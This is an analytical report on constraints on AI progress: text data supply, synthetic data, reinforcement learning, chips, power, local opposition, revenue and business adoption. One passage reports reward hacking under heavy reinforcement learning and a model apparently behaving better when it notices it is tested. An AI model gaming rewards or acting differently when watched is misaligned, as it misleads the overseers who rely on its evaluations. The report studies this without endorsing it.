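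OpenAI has not disclosed what caused the change. One explanation is that it was catching up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research and spare computing power in quick succession. If so, the steep stretch is a one-off and nobody should extrapolate it. But this explanation still counts against a data shortage, because the catch-up could only work if enough data was left to learn from.

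Until December 2026, all of this evidence came from one company, OpenAI. Anthropic then published its own loss curve, and 机器之心 reports the values. The loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, or about 0.02 a year. An unreleased model reached 0.225 in November, or about 0.04 a year since April. The two companies' loss levels are not comparable. Techkoll reports that METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but that the acceleration is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had been falling more steadily beforehand.

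If the loss curve flattens in the future, that would not prove a shortage of data either. Some of what people write is unpredictable however good the model is, so loss has a floor, and nobody knows where it is. A curve approaching that floor would look much like one flattened by a lack of data. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists the unknown floor among the difficulties that Pachocki had already pointed out.

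### Earlier predictions of a wall

In 2022, Epoch first forecast that developers would run out of high-quality text before 2026. (Epoch's later summary gives the date as 2024, and O'Brien gives 2026.) Villalobos and colleagues explain that they had underestimated the supply. They had counted about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text, roughly half of it from carefully edited sources such as books and scientific papers. Other researchers then found that well-filtered web pages can train a model better than edited collections, which raised the estimate about fivefold. The discovery that models can learn from repeated passes over the same data raised it by another two to five times.

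The amount of text in the world had hardly changed, but researchers had learned that more of it was usable. Forecasts of scarcity often have this weakness, because the usable stock depends on technique, and technique improves fastest when people expect a shortage.

A different prediction spread in late 2024, when released models seemed to be gaining little from larger pretraining runs. In January 2025, Caputo wrote in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that there was "growing evidence" that pretraining might be hitting a wall, and that major companies were turning to other methods. This was roughly accurate for OpenAI's pretraining, since its loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

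A lack of text probably wasn't why OpenAI's loss stopped falling. GPT-4.5, a larger model released in early 2025, reached a loss of about 0.876, compared with 0.904 for GPT-4o, so a bigger model could evidently still learn more from the data OpenAI had. The company's next models went back to a higher loss, which looks more like a decision about cost than a data limit. Anthropic's loss also stayed at 0.279 across three versions of its Sonnet model between June 2024 and February 2025, then started falling again.

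The prediction that capability growth would stall was wrong. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 37 benchmarks into one score, and the best available model's score began rising faster in 2024. Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that, ironically, the faster trend began just when people were saying that pretraining had hit a wall.

### Getting more out of text

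Developers have several ways to get more out of the existing text or add to it. They publish little about how they use these methods, so the evidence that they work is stronger for some than for others.

The cheapest way around the shortage is to train on the same text more than once. The 300 trillion figure already allows for several passes, so the forecast already includes part of this gain. A developer can also train a bigger model on the same text, going below the balance of 20 tokens per parameter. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that this could be worth as much as another hundredfold increase in compute before the gains level off, but the resulting model would be expensive to run. No figures from the leading developers show how far they have taken either method.

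A second possibility is *synthetic data*, text that one AI model writes to train another. In 2024 Villalobos and colleagues thought it reliably improved models only in fairly narrow areas such as mathematics and coding. By December 2026, according to 机器之心, Kaplan was citing synthetic data, experiments and reinforcement learning as reasons Anthropic still needs so much computing power. This is good evidence that a leading developer uses synthetic data heavily, but it doesn't show how much capability the data adds.

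The main objection is *model collapse*, in which models that train on AI-written text get steadily worse. Nicolas Papernot, a computer engineer at the University of Toronto, told O'Brien that training on such text is like photocopying a photocopy, because some information is lost each time. Papernot's research also found that the process can entrench mistakes and biases already in the data.

The photocopy comparison fits a model trained only on unchecked AI output. A developer can avoid this by keeping human text in the training data and discarding bad AI output. Suppose a model gets a certain kind of maths problem right one time in ten. It writes a thousand solutions, and a program discards every one with a wrong answer. The next model trains on the hundred or so that remain. This collection is far more accurate than the model that produced it, because the program added information about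 which answers were right.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2024 that both synthetic and human data can be low quality. Developers need a way to tell good text from bad, whatever its source. The reply to Papernot is therefore convincing for mathematics and code, but much less so for essays on foreign policy, because no program can pick out the good ones. The published loss curves show no sign of collapse at OpenAI or Anthropic, but neither company has revealed how much of its training text is synthetic.

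Images and video could add a lot of training data. By Epoch's rule of thumb, a second of video is equivalent to about 30 tokens, so an hour is equivalent to about 108,000, roughly as many as a full-length novel. It's less clear how much a language model learns from an hour of video. Villalobos and colleagues noted in 2024 that other kinds of data, such as astronomical measurements, had not yet proved useful for training language models. We can't tell from the loss curves, because they measure how well models predict text and don't separate out the effect of other media.

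Developers can also pay for data. By 2024, OpenAI and Google were signing deals for Reddit posts and news articles. Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch doubted that paying millions of people to write new text would make economic sense. They also thought developers were unlikely to use private messages at scale, because of legal problems and because the messages belong to competing platforms. At the time, developers spent far more on compute than on data, and the researchers expected that to reverse if data became the bottleneck. Spending on data is therefore worth watching, since a developer that is short of data should be willing to pay more for it.

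### Learning from checkable tasks

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks is the way around a data shortage with the best evidence, and it needs very little new text. A model attempts a problem many times, and a program checks each attempt, for instance by running the code or comparing the final number with the correct one. Training then makes the kind of reasoning that led to correct attempts more likely. The developer must supply problems and a way to check the answers, but nobody has to write solutions for the model to imitate.

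OpenAI's models show how far this can go while pretraining stands still. The scores below come from Anthropic's internal version of the ECI.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, yet o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than all three but scores below o1 and o3, which had far more reinforcement learning. Scores also rose from 130 to 140.5 across three of Anthropic's Sonnet models with the same loss. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that a model's loss usually indicates the least it can do, but not the most.

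The effect was large enough to change the overall trend. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the acceleration in its index roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and with the growing use of reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that reasoning models jumped in performance immediately and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

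The gain from reinforcement learning also seems to have lasted. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, the pseudonymous analyst nostalgebraist examined each company's best models separately. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, and each company then kept its new pace. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic's acceleration was the same gain from reinforcement learning, arriving later.

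Ivanov's analysis suggests how fast capability would grow if pretraining stopped improving. Among the 19 downloadable models, ECI scores at equal pretraining loss rose by about 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best downloadable models overall. Progress at a fixed loss was therefore about 52% as fast (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If a text shortage froze pretraining loss and these figures carried over to the leading developers, capability would still grow at about half its present pace. Ivanov is unsure whether the figures carry over. A developer that could no longer improve its pretraining would probably put more money into reinforcement learning, and the gains from that might grow or run out.

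Loss can also fall without a matching jump in capability indices, as METR found when OpenAI's loss fell suddenly in 2026. According to Techkoll, three METR researchers have suggested a possible explanation, which is that models also differ in how well they use a longer answer. If so, a company could get better at this while its loss hardly changes, or lower its loss while hardly getting better at this.

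This workaround may make models less safe. Discussing OpenAI's proposal for common limits on loss, Kaplan warned that restricting pretraining alone would push developers towards smaller models with much heavier reinforcement learning. A shortage of text would push them the same way. If a task awards points incorrectly, a model can learn to earn them in unintended ways, and more intensive training makes this worse. Among four models given the same later training, those with stronger pretraining showed less misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's automated tests. Scores fell from 3.19 for the smallest model to 2.67 for the largest. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary. The largest model was also the most likely to notice that it was being tested, which may be why it behaved better.

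If Kaplan is right, limits on pretraining could slow capability growth but still make each new model somewhat more dangerous than it would otherwise have been.

### Work that is hard to check

Programs can't grade work on many important tasks. A computer can test code in seconds, but it may take ten years to learn whether a line of research was worth pursuing. A company that enters a new market sees the result only once, and that result depends on luck and competitors as well as the decision. Records of such work are sparse because people write down their decisions more often than the alternatives they rejected. Filtering synthetic data to prevent model collapse also fails here, because nothing can reliably separate good examples from bad ones.

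Developers can get around this mainly by having people or other AI models grade the work. Expert graders are slow and expensive, and the training rewards whatever persuades the grader, which may not be correct. Anthropic already runs thousands of training environments, and Kaplan's warning about faulty scoring applies most strongly where the right score is a matter of opinion.

The other way is to rely on transfer, in the hope that a model which gets better at proofs and programs also gets better at judgement. So far the transfer looks incomplete. The early CRUX tests suggest that AI agents cannot yet do open-ended research, and METR has found that agents do worse on messy work than on tidy, self-contained tasks. A data shortage would produce these gaps, but so would poor memory or a tendency to lose track of long projects, and nobody has yet separated the causes.

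The two shortages therefore get different grades. The claim that a shortage of public text slows capability growth is graded *contradicted*. The 2022 forecast implied that high-quality text would have run short by now, yet capability growth has sped up and pretraining loss has begun to fall faster. This grade covers evidence up to December 2026. A shortage around 2028 remains possible, but it would be graded weak because it is a forecast without a measured effect. Villalobos and colleagues never expected such a shortage to stop progress, and predicted that investment in synthetic data, other media and more efficient learning would succeed.

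There is *weak* evidence that a shortage of data on hard-to-check work slows capability growth. The mechanism is plausible, and the known ways around the shortage are less reliable for this kind of work, but no study has measured how much the shortage slows progress. The grade would rise if models kept improving at checkable tasks but stalled on the rest despite heavy spending on expert data.

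## Do chips, electricity and local opposition limit computing power?

Developers can reuse text, but each increase in computing power needs new chips, a building to house them and electricity to run them. Buyers already want more AI chips than manufacturers can make, and some American towns are refusing to host data centres. Computing power has kept growing quickly anyway, and better algorithms let developers do more with the chips they have.

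### How fast computing power is growing

Training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. The supply of chips is growing more slowly. The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that total capacity grew 2.6-fold over a year.

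The chip designer Nvidia took in $115.8 billion in the quarter to late October 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). About 93% came from data centres, and the company expects roughly $130 billion in the next quarter. Computing power is growing faster than this revenue, because a dollar spent on AI chips buys about 49% more performance each year.

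Training compute can temporarily grow faster than the supply of chips because leading developers have been training each model for longer and taking a larger share of the world's chips. Neither trend can continue indefinitely. Epoch AI found that training runs have lengthened by about 1.4-fold a year and will reach nine months around 2027. Runs longer than that make little economic sense, since a rival who starts later with better chips and methods can overtake them. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold.

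Epoch AI estimates that most AI computing power still goes to organisations other than the leading laboratories, so the laboratories have room to take a larger share. Suppose one developer has a tenth of the world's total and quadruples its computing power every year, while the total grows 2.6-fold. After four years it would have more than half. During the sixth year it would need more than exists, and from then on it could grow only as fast as the total.

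### Chips and memory

A leading AI chip combines a processor with stacks of *high-bandwidth memory*, which feed it data quickly. A process called *advanced packaging* joins the two. Epoch AI calculated that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's supply of this memory and of the main kind of advanced packaging, but only about 12% of the most advanced processor manufacturing.

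When demand rises, AI companies can get more advanced processors by outbidding the makers of phones and personal computers for factory time. The memory and the packaging have almost no other buyers to outbid, so AI companies have to wait for manufacturers to expand.

By March 2026 the shortage had spread to processors. Chiam et al. (2026), writing for the research firm SemiAnalysis, described a shortage of wafers, the silicon discs from which manufacturers cut processors, at the Taiwanese company TSMC. Rental prices were rising even for Nvidia's Hopper chips, which were almost two generations old. Anthropic had added $6 billion of annualised revenue in February, and the analysts thought it would have added more with more computing power. The memory maker Micron had sold all its high-bandwidth memory through 2026, according to eWeek's *AI Chip Bottlenecks Put Enterprise Plans Under Pressure*.

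Growth in sales of computing power has slowed, probably in part because of limits on supply. The computing power sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown 2.5-fold a year since. Some slowdown was inevitable, because 2023 included a one-off rush after the release of ChatGPT. But Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026, still describes demand as exceeding supply, so manufacturing probably limits sales more than a lack of customers does. Even at the slower rate, the computing power sold each quarter doubles every nine months.

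Better chip designs ease the shortage. Shipments of Google's TPU chips rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, but their combined computing power doubled because the newer chips were more powerful. Epoch AI also found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Raw computing power counts only arithmetic operations, so it misses improvements in memory and in communication between chips, which the measure for agents includes.

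The shortage is much worse in some places than others. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which uses the company's own chips, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the Tennessee site that Epoch AI ranks as the world's largest.

### Electricity

A large data centre usually needs a new connection to the electricity grid. The utility has to check whether its lines and power stations can carry the load, and may have to build more. This can take years, so a developer may have its chips before it can switch them on.

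Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimated in January 2026 that the AI chips it tracks would draw over 10 gigawatts, not counting the equipment around them. The largest single data center sites are approaching one gigawatt, enough to power roughly a million American homes.

Epoch AI estimates that developers can still build gigawatt sites in about two years. That is evidence against a hard limit, but an average build time leaves out projects that don't go ahead, such as sites that never get a power connection. Chip sales may not reveal a power shortage either, because Nvidia records revenue when it sells a chip, whether or not the buyer has the power to run it.

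A developer can avoid waiting for the grid by generating electricity on site, as xAI did with gas turbines in Memphis, or by splitting a training run between several smaller sites. Both options add cost and complexity, but a company that expects to earn billions from a new model may accept that. Electricity influences where developers build and how much they pay. Its effect on the total growth of computing power is harder to establish, because a data centre may be delayed by a lack of chips, permits or builders as well as power.

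### Local opposition

Residents object to data centres because of their effects on electricity bills, water and land. The effect of this opposition is easier to measure than that of power shortages, because local governments usually decide on projects in public. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* counted 75 American projects that local opposition blocked or delayed that quarter, roughly matching the scale of all of 2025. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) gives the same tracker's second-quarter figures. McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) reports third-quarter data from another tracker, Relae, which counted only projects that stopped altogether.

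| Quarter of 2026 | Source | What it counts | Projects | Planned investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | 75 | $130 billion |
| Second | TechSpot | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| Third | McLaren | Cancelled | 16 | $64 billion |

Because the definition changed, the table can't show whether opposition weakened after the spring. Cancellations alone more than doubled, from seven in the third quarter of 2025 to 16. Local governments formally rejected seven of the 16, zoning bans stopped four, and developers withdrew the other five.

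State politicians filed more than 300 bills about data centres in the first six weeks of 2026, and politicians in 14 states proposed a statewide moratorium, or temporary ban, on new sites. Maine came within one House vote of passing the first such ban.

Projects worth $198 billion were disrupted in the first half of the year, a large sum even for an industry whose worldwide capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year. But comparing the two figures overstates the effect, because a project's announced value covers several years of spending, many of these projects were only delayed, and a developer that loses one site can look for another.

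The full effect of local opposition is also not yet visible. If a large site takes about two years to build, most of the capacity that opened in 2026 got its permits before the opposition spread, and the projects cancelled in 2026 would have opened around 2028. The 2.6-fold growth in capacity is therefore weak evidence that opponents have failed.

If opponents permanently stopped a quarter of all planned capacity every year, annual additions would still grow 2.5-fold a year, and the industry would reach any given level of additions just under four months late. To reduce the growth rate, opponents would have to stop a larger share each year than the year before. A national moratorium could reduce the growth rate within the United States, and by November 2026 some leading House Democrats were calling for one.

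### How a 2024 forecast has held up

In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* examined whether training compute could keep growing about fourfold a year for the rest of the decade. It considered four possible limits: power, chips, training data, and the time signals take to pass through a very large model. It concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10^29 operations would probably be feasible by 2030, with power and chips as the tightest limits.

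The study predicted that memory and packaging would be the bottlenecks in chip production, and in 2025 they were. Its growth rate also looks reasonable, since Epoch AI now estimates fivefold growth a year, with a 90% confidence interval from fourfold to sixfold. The study did not include local opposition among its four limits, but it would belong there now.

It is less clear whether the largest runs are still growing fast enough to reach the 2024 study's figure. In mid-2026 the largest run Epoch AI knew of was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. If the largest runs grew fivefold a year from mid-2026, they would reach that figure in the spring of 2030. But Grok 4 came out in July 2025, so either the largest runs had stopped growing for a year or outsiders could no longer see them. Kaplan's remark that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute were typically too high adds to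 the doubt, because the fivefold trend also relies on such estimates.

The study examined how much compute developers could use, but not whether they would need that much. Anthropic's experience in 2026 suggests that they may not.

### Doing more with the same chips

Most of Anthropic's 2026 models were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, according to Kaplan, and some of those models advanced the frontier. That figure is a fifth of the estimate for Grok 4. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Kaplan considers training compute an inadequate indicator of what a model can do because algorithms have improved so quickly.

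The figure includes both pretraining and reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong thread. Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply that "most" means Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more. Nesov guesses that one version of Fable used 3 × 10^26, but nobody outside Anthropic can check this.

Colossus 2 has the computing capacity of about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. If each chip did 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of its maximum, the site could finish a training run of 10^26 operations in roughly two days. A shortage of chips is therefore unlikely to stop a leading developer from training one more model of that size.

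*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about sixfold a year. The estimate comes from placing models and benchmarks on a single scale, which allows comparisons between models that were never tested on the same benchmarks.

Estimates vary widely. An earlier paper, also led by Ho, found gains of about threefold a year for pretraining alone between 2012 and 2023. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimated gains of 16-fold to 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025. It includes the later stages of training and tracks the model that reached each level of capability with the least computing power. These rates may not apply at the frontier, because matching a level that somebody else has already reached may be easier than reaching it first.

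*Effective compute* is training compute multiplied by efficiency. The table shows how it would grow if training compute stopped growing and efficiency kept improving at each of these rates. The last column compares growth on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling counts equally.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Effective compute per year, training compute growing fivefold | Effective compute per year, training compute frozen | Share of the pace that remains |
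|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 15× | 3× | 41% |
| 6× | 30× | 6× | 53% |
| 16× | 80× | 16× | 63% |
| 60× | 300× | 60× | 72% |

At the sixfold rate, progress would continue at slightly more than half its pace if training compute stopped growing. Effective compute would double every 4.6 months instead of every 2.4, and over three years it would grow 216-fold instead of 27,000-fold. A permanent halt would therefore slow progress greatly, but no chip shortage, power shortage or local campaign has come close to causing one.

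### Better algorithms also take computing power

The table assumes that efficiency would keep improving at the same rate after compute stopped growing. It probably wouldn't, because finding better algorithms takes compute for experiments.

Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Most of that went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone. Although most of its models needed fairly little compute to train, the company was buying far more compute than before.

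Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) modelled this dependence in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. In their model, spending on compute buys bigger training runs and also leads to better algorithms. Since compute and METR's time horizons both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, they derive that the growth rate of time horizons must be proportional to that of compute. If compute grew about 2.2-fold a year instead of fivefold, which is half as fast on a logarithmic scale, the time horizon would take twice as long to double. If compute stopped growing, the time horizon would stop lengthening.

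The steady growth the model relies on has since ended. METR's doubling time has fallen from about seven months to 3.6, while Epoch AI still puts the growth of training compute at fivefold a year. Something other than training compute must have sped up progress. It may have been research compute, in which case the broader argument still holds, though the simple proportion does not.

*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) adopts a milder version, a formula by Ryan Greenblatt. The formula has the same form as Cotra's, but with exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for research compute.

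Under this formula, if a developer lost half its research compute and kept the same labour, software progress would slow to 0.5^0.45, or about 73%, of its former pace. A sixfold yearly gain in efficiency would become about 3.7-fold.

Some algorithms also help mainly when training runs are large. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which a design saves 10% of the compute in a small run but makes a large one four times as efficient. If runs stopped growing, these gains would run out. Davidson expects the effect on progress to be small. He guesses that companies measure their algorithmic progress every few months, when the scale of training has hardly changed, so their figures include little of this kind of gain. The companies have not published the data needed to check this.

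The overall grade for physical limits on computing power is *partial*. Chip and memory manufacturing has a measured effect, since shortages and rising rental prices show that buyers want more than factories can supply, but efficiency gains offset much of this effect. Local opposition, also *partial*, has stopped projects in particular places but has not visibly affected total capacity so far. The evidence that electricity slows total growth is *weak* because it rests mainly on a plausible mechanism. The overall grade would rise to *strong* if efficiency gains slowed at the same time as growth in installed capacity fell well below 2.5-fold a year around 2028, when the sites cancelled in 2026 would have opened.

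## Do market saturation and slow adoption hold AI back?

Developers buy chips and electricity with revenue and money from investors, who expect the revenue to keep growing. Sales therefore pay for larger AI systems and spread them through the economy. Two forces could oppose this driver. *Saturation* means customers stop increasing their spending, so revenue levels off and investment falls. *Slow adoption* means organisations take years to change how they work, so AI's effects on society lag behind its capabilities.

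Market saturation would slow the growth of AI capabilities, while slow adoption offsets that growth. The two are unlikely to occur together, because if most businesses have yet to start using AI, there is probably room for more sales. By late 2026, revenue had levelled off at one leading developer but not across the market, and businesses were adopting AI much more slowly than it was improving.

### OpenAI's flat autumn

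The Wall Street Journal, citing anonymous sources, reported that OpenAI ended November 2026 with annualised revenue of about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below the company's expectations (cited in Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*). The report partly blamed the poor reception of OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2. Insiders also said that customers had not increased their spending (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*).

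OpenAI replied that it is "rapidly growing", that its annualised revenue from businesses doubled in the third quarter, and that its advertising sales are rising quickly. This is consistent with the report, because the third quarter ended in September, just as the flat stretch began.

Annualised revenue is an informal measure that takes a company's revenue over a short period, such as a month, and scales it up to a year, so $50 billion a year means about $4.2 billion a month. The $70 billion that several news outlets reported for OpenAI in September and the later $50 billion figure count sales differently, so the gap between them does not mean that OpenAI lost $20 billion of sales, as Mills (2026) explains in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*. If a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider that keeps $20, Anthropic records $100 of revenue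 and a $20 expense. For certain sales of this kind, OpenAI records only the $80 it receives. The $70 billion figure was an attempt to restate OpenAI's revenue by Anthropic's method, because investors wanted to compare the two companies.

Two months is a short time to judge from, because OpenAI's growth is uneven. Its revenue rose 18% in the second quarter of 2026 and almost 50% in the third, to $10 billion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). The next quarterly result will probably show strong growth even if the plateau is real. At a steady $50 billion a year, OpenAI would take in $12.5 billion in the fourth quarter, 25% more than in the third. The plateau would only become obvious in the results for early 2027.

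### The rest of the market

| Company | Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | Compared with a year earlier | Profit margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $10 billion | Almost 3× | −109% (adjusted) |
| Anthropic | $17 billion | 12× | 15% (adjusted) |
| Google Cloud | $30.7 billion | 2× | 36.2% |

OpenAI's margin means it lost $1.09 for every dollar of revenue, or $10.9 billion. (Landymore gives an operating loss of $13.5 billion, which probably includes costs that the adjusted figure leaves out.) The margin had improved from −150% in the second quarter, but the dollar loss still grew because revenue was larger.

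Anthropic's growth has slowed too. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that its revenue rose 47% in the third quarter, compared with 144% in the second. Some slowdown in percentage terms is normal as a company gets bigger, but the increase in Anthropic's quarterly revenue also shrank in dollars, from almost $7 billion in the second quarter to about $5.4 billion in the third.

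Anthropic made an operating loss that quarter mainly because it was buying computing power at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under its long-term contracts. A lack of demand may not explain the loss, since a company running out of customers would have less reason to pay that premium. However, some of the computing power went to research.

Google Cloud's revenue doubled, but not all of the growth came from people using AI. Sales of complete systems built around Google's AI chips were "a meaningful contributor", according to a statement quoted in *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* (Haranas, 2026). A company that buys such a system expects to need computing power, but its own customers may use less than it expects. Traffic measures use more directly. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that other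 companies' software sent and received nearly 32 billion tokens a minute through Google's models, 40% more than three months earlier.

OpenAI and Anthropic together took in about $27 billion in the third quarter, up from about $18 billion in the second and more than five times as much as a year earlier. The total is imprecise because the two companies use different accounting, but not so imprecise that the market could have stopped growing.

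Customers also move between developers quickly. In early November, The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) described OpenAI as regaining momentum while Anthropic slowed. A month later OpenAI was in trouble, and Forlini cited data showing that Google's newest model was gaining market share. OpenAI's plateau could therefore mean it is losing customers to competitors that are still growing. Fourth-quarter figures from all three companies would help settle this.

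### Falling prices

Revenue can also level off while people use more AI, if prices fall fast enough. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, push prices down because several companies can offer the same model and compete on the cost of running it. Amazon entered the open-weight market in December 2026 with a model called Ergo. The best open-weight models are only months behind the leading models, so a developer can charge a high price for a given level of capability only for those few months.

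So far, price cuts have taken a small share of Anthropic's revenue. The company reported that lower prices on new model versions and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Without these cuts and discounts, revenue would have grown by about 52% instead of 47%, so they explain little of the slowdown in growth from 144%. Anthropic did not say how much of the $600 million was a response to open-weight models and how much to rivals such as OpenAI.

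Lower prices can also bring in more customers. OpenAI's third-quarter rebound followed price cuts that Bloomberg's reporters called aggressive, as well as new models and a push into AI agents.

Price competition may even strengthen the driver. If last year's capability earns almost nothing, a developer has to keep building better models to earn anything. This pushes capability forward only while investors are willing to pay for the next model.

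### Has investment fallen?

Large cloud companies are increasing their capital investment. If market saturation were slowing AI, they should be cutting it, or at least cutting their plans. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports an estimate by the research firm TrendForce that nine of these companies, including Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Alibaba, will spend $957 billion in 2026, 106% more than the year before. TrendForce expects another 60% increase in 2027, to more than $1.5 trillion, and had previously forecast 50%.

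Investors are less comfortable than these plans suggest. Alphabet, Google's parent company, expects its capital spending to rise from $200 billion in 2026 to $300 billion in 2027. It already spends more cash than its business brings in, and it raised $84.8 billion by selling shares in June. Its share price fell more than 11% when it published its third-quarter results, although slower growth in search advertising also contributed. *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) quotes the analyst Luke Lango, who called this a "how do we pay for it" problem and not a "nobody wants it" problem. A shortage of finance could slow AI even if customers kept buying more.

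OpenAI shows early signs of a funding shortage. It has struggled to complete a $20 billion funding round, even after lowering its target valuation and the amount it sought. But it reportedly has $130 billion on its balance sheet and expects to burn $45 billion this year. At that rate the money would last almost three years, so a plateau would not necessarily force OpenAI to cut back soon. Investors were also still willing to fund other AI companies, and put $81 billion into Anthropic when it went public in November.

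Market saturation would probably take time to have an effect. Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing power and infrastructure, or about 13 times its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. Commitments on this scale would keep construction going for a while after sales weakened. They would also make the eventual crisis worse, because Anthropic would owe far more than it earned. Saturation could slow the construction of new capacity, but somebody could still use the finished data centres, perhaps at a lower price.

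### How many businesses use AI

The best official measure of AI adoption in the United States is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. Every two weeks, the bureau asks a nationally representative sample of businesses with employees whether they have used AI in the last two weeks. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between December 2025 and early May 2026, 17% to 20% said yes and 20% to 23% expected to be using it within six months.

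Comparisons with earlier years need care because the survey question changed. Until November 2025 the bureau asked about AI used "in producing goods or services", and since then it has asked about "any business function". A firm that uses AI only to write job advertisements might have answered no to the first question and yes to the second. The Federal Reserve (2026) reports that about 9% of firms planned at the start of 2025 to use AI within six months, and that adoption in mid-2025 matched those plans. By the end of the year the figure was about 18%, but much of this apparent doubling may have come from the new wording. Poleg therefore plots the two wordings as separate lines on a chart of the survey.

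Other ways of counting give higher figures.

| What it measures | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of firms using AI | November 2025 to January 2026 | 18% |
| The same, with each firm weighted by its number of employees | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% |
| Share of individuals using generative AI for work | November 2025 | About 41% |
| Share of firms using AI | Second quarter of 2026 | Just over 21% |

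The first two rows come from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), which analysed a set of AI questions added to the Census survey. The second figure is higher because large firms use AI more. The third comes from a separate survey of individuals, which *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compared with the Census results. Some of the gap between firms and individuals may come from employees using AI that their employers haven't adopted, as the AI Futures Project argued about doctors and ChatGPT.

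AI adoption is growing far more slowly than capability. The share of firms using AI rose by 68% in the year to September 2025 under the old survey question, and from 18% to just over 21% in about half a year under the new one. At that latter pace, the share would take about two years to double. Over the same period, the time horizon of the best models would grow about a hundredfold at METR's latest rate.

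Firms' forecasts suggest that better models have not sped up adoption much. TechInformed describes a working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis that compares how many firms expected to use AI with how many were using it six months later. In late 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter, but it grew by only 14%. In late 2025, just over 20% expected to use AI, and just over 21% were using it six months later. If the rapid progress of early 2026 had persuaded many reluctant firms to start, use should have exceeded the forecast by more. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that organisations set the pace of adoption, at least for the decision to start using AI.

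### Heavier use by existing customers

Counting the firms that use AI doesn't measure how much they use it. A firm that asked a chatbot to tidy up one email in the past two weeks answers yes to the Census question, and so does a firm whose AI agents write most of its software. If the first firm came to use AI as heavily as the second, the survey would show no change.

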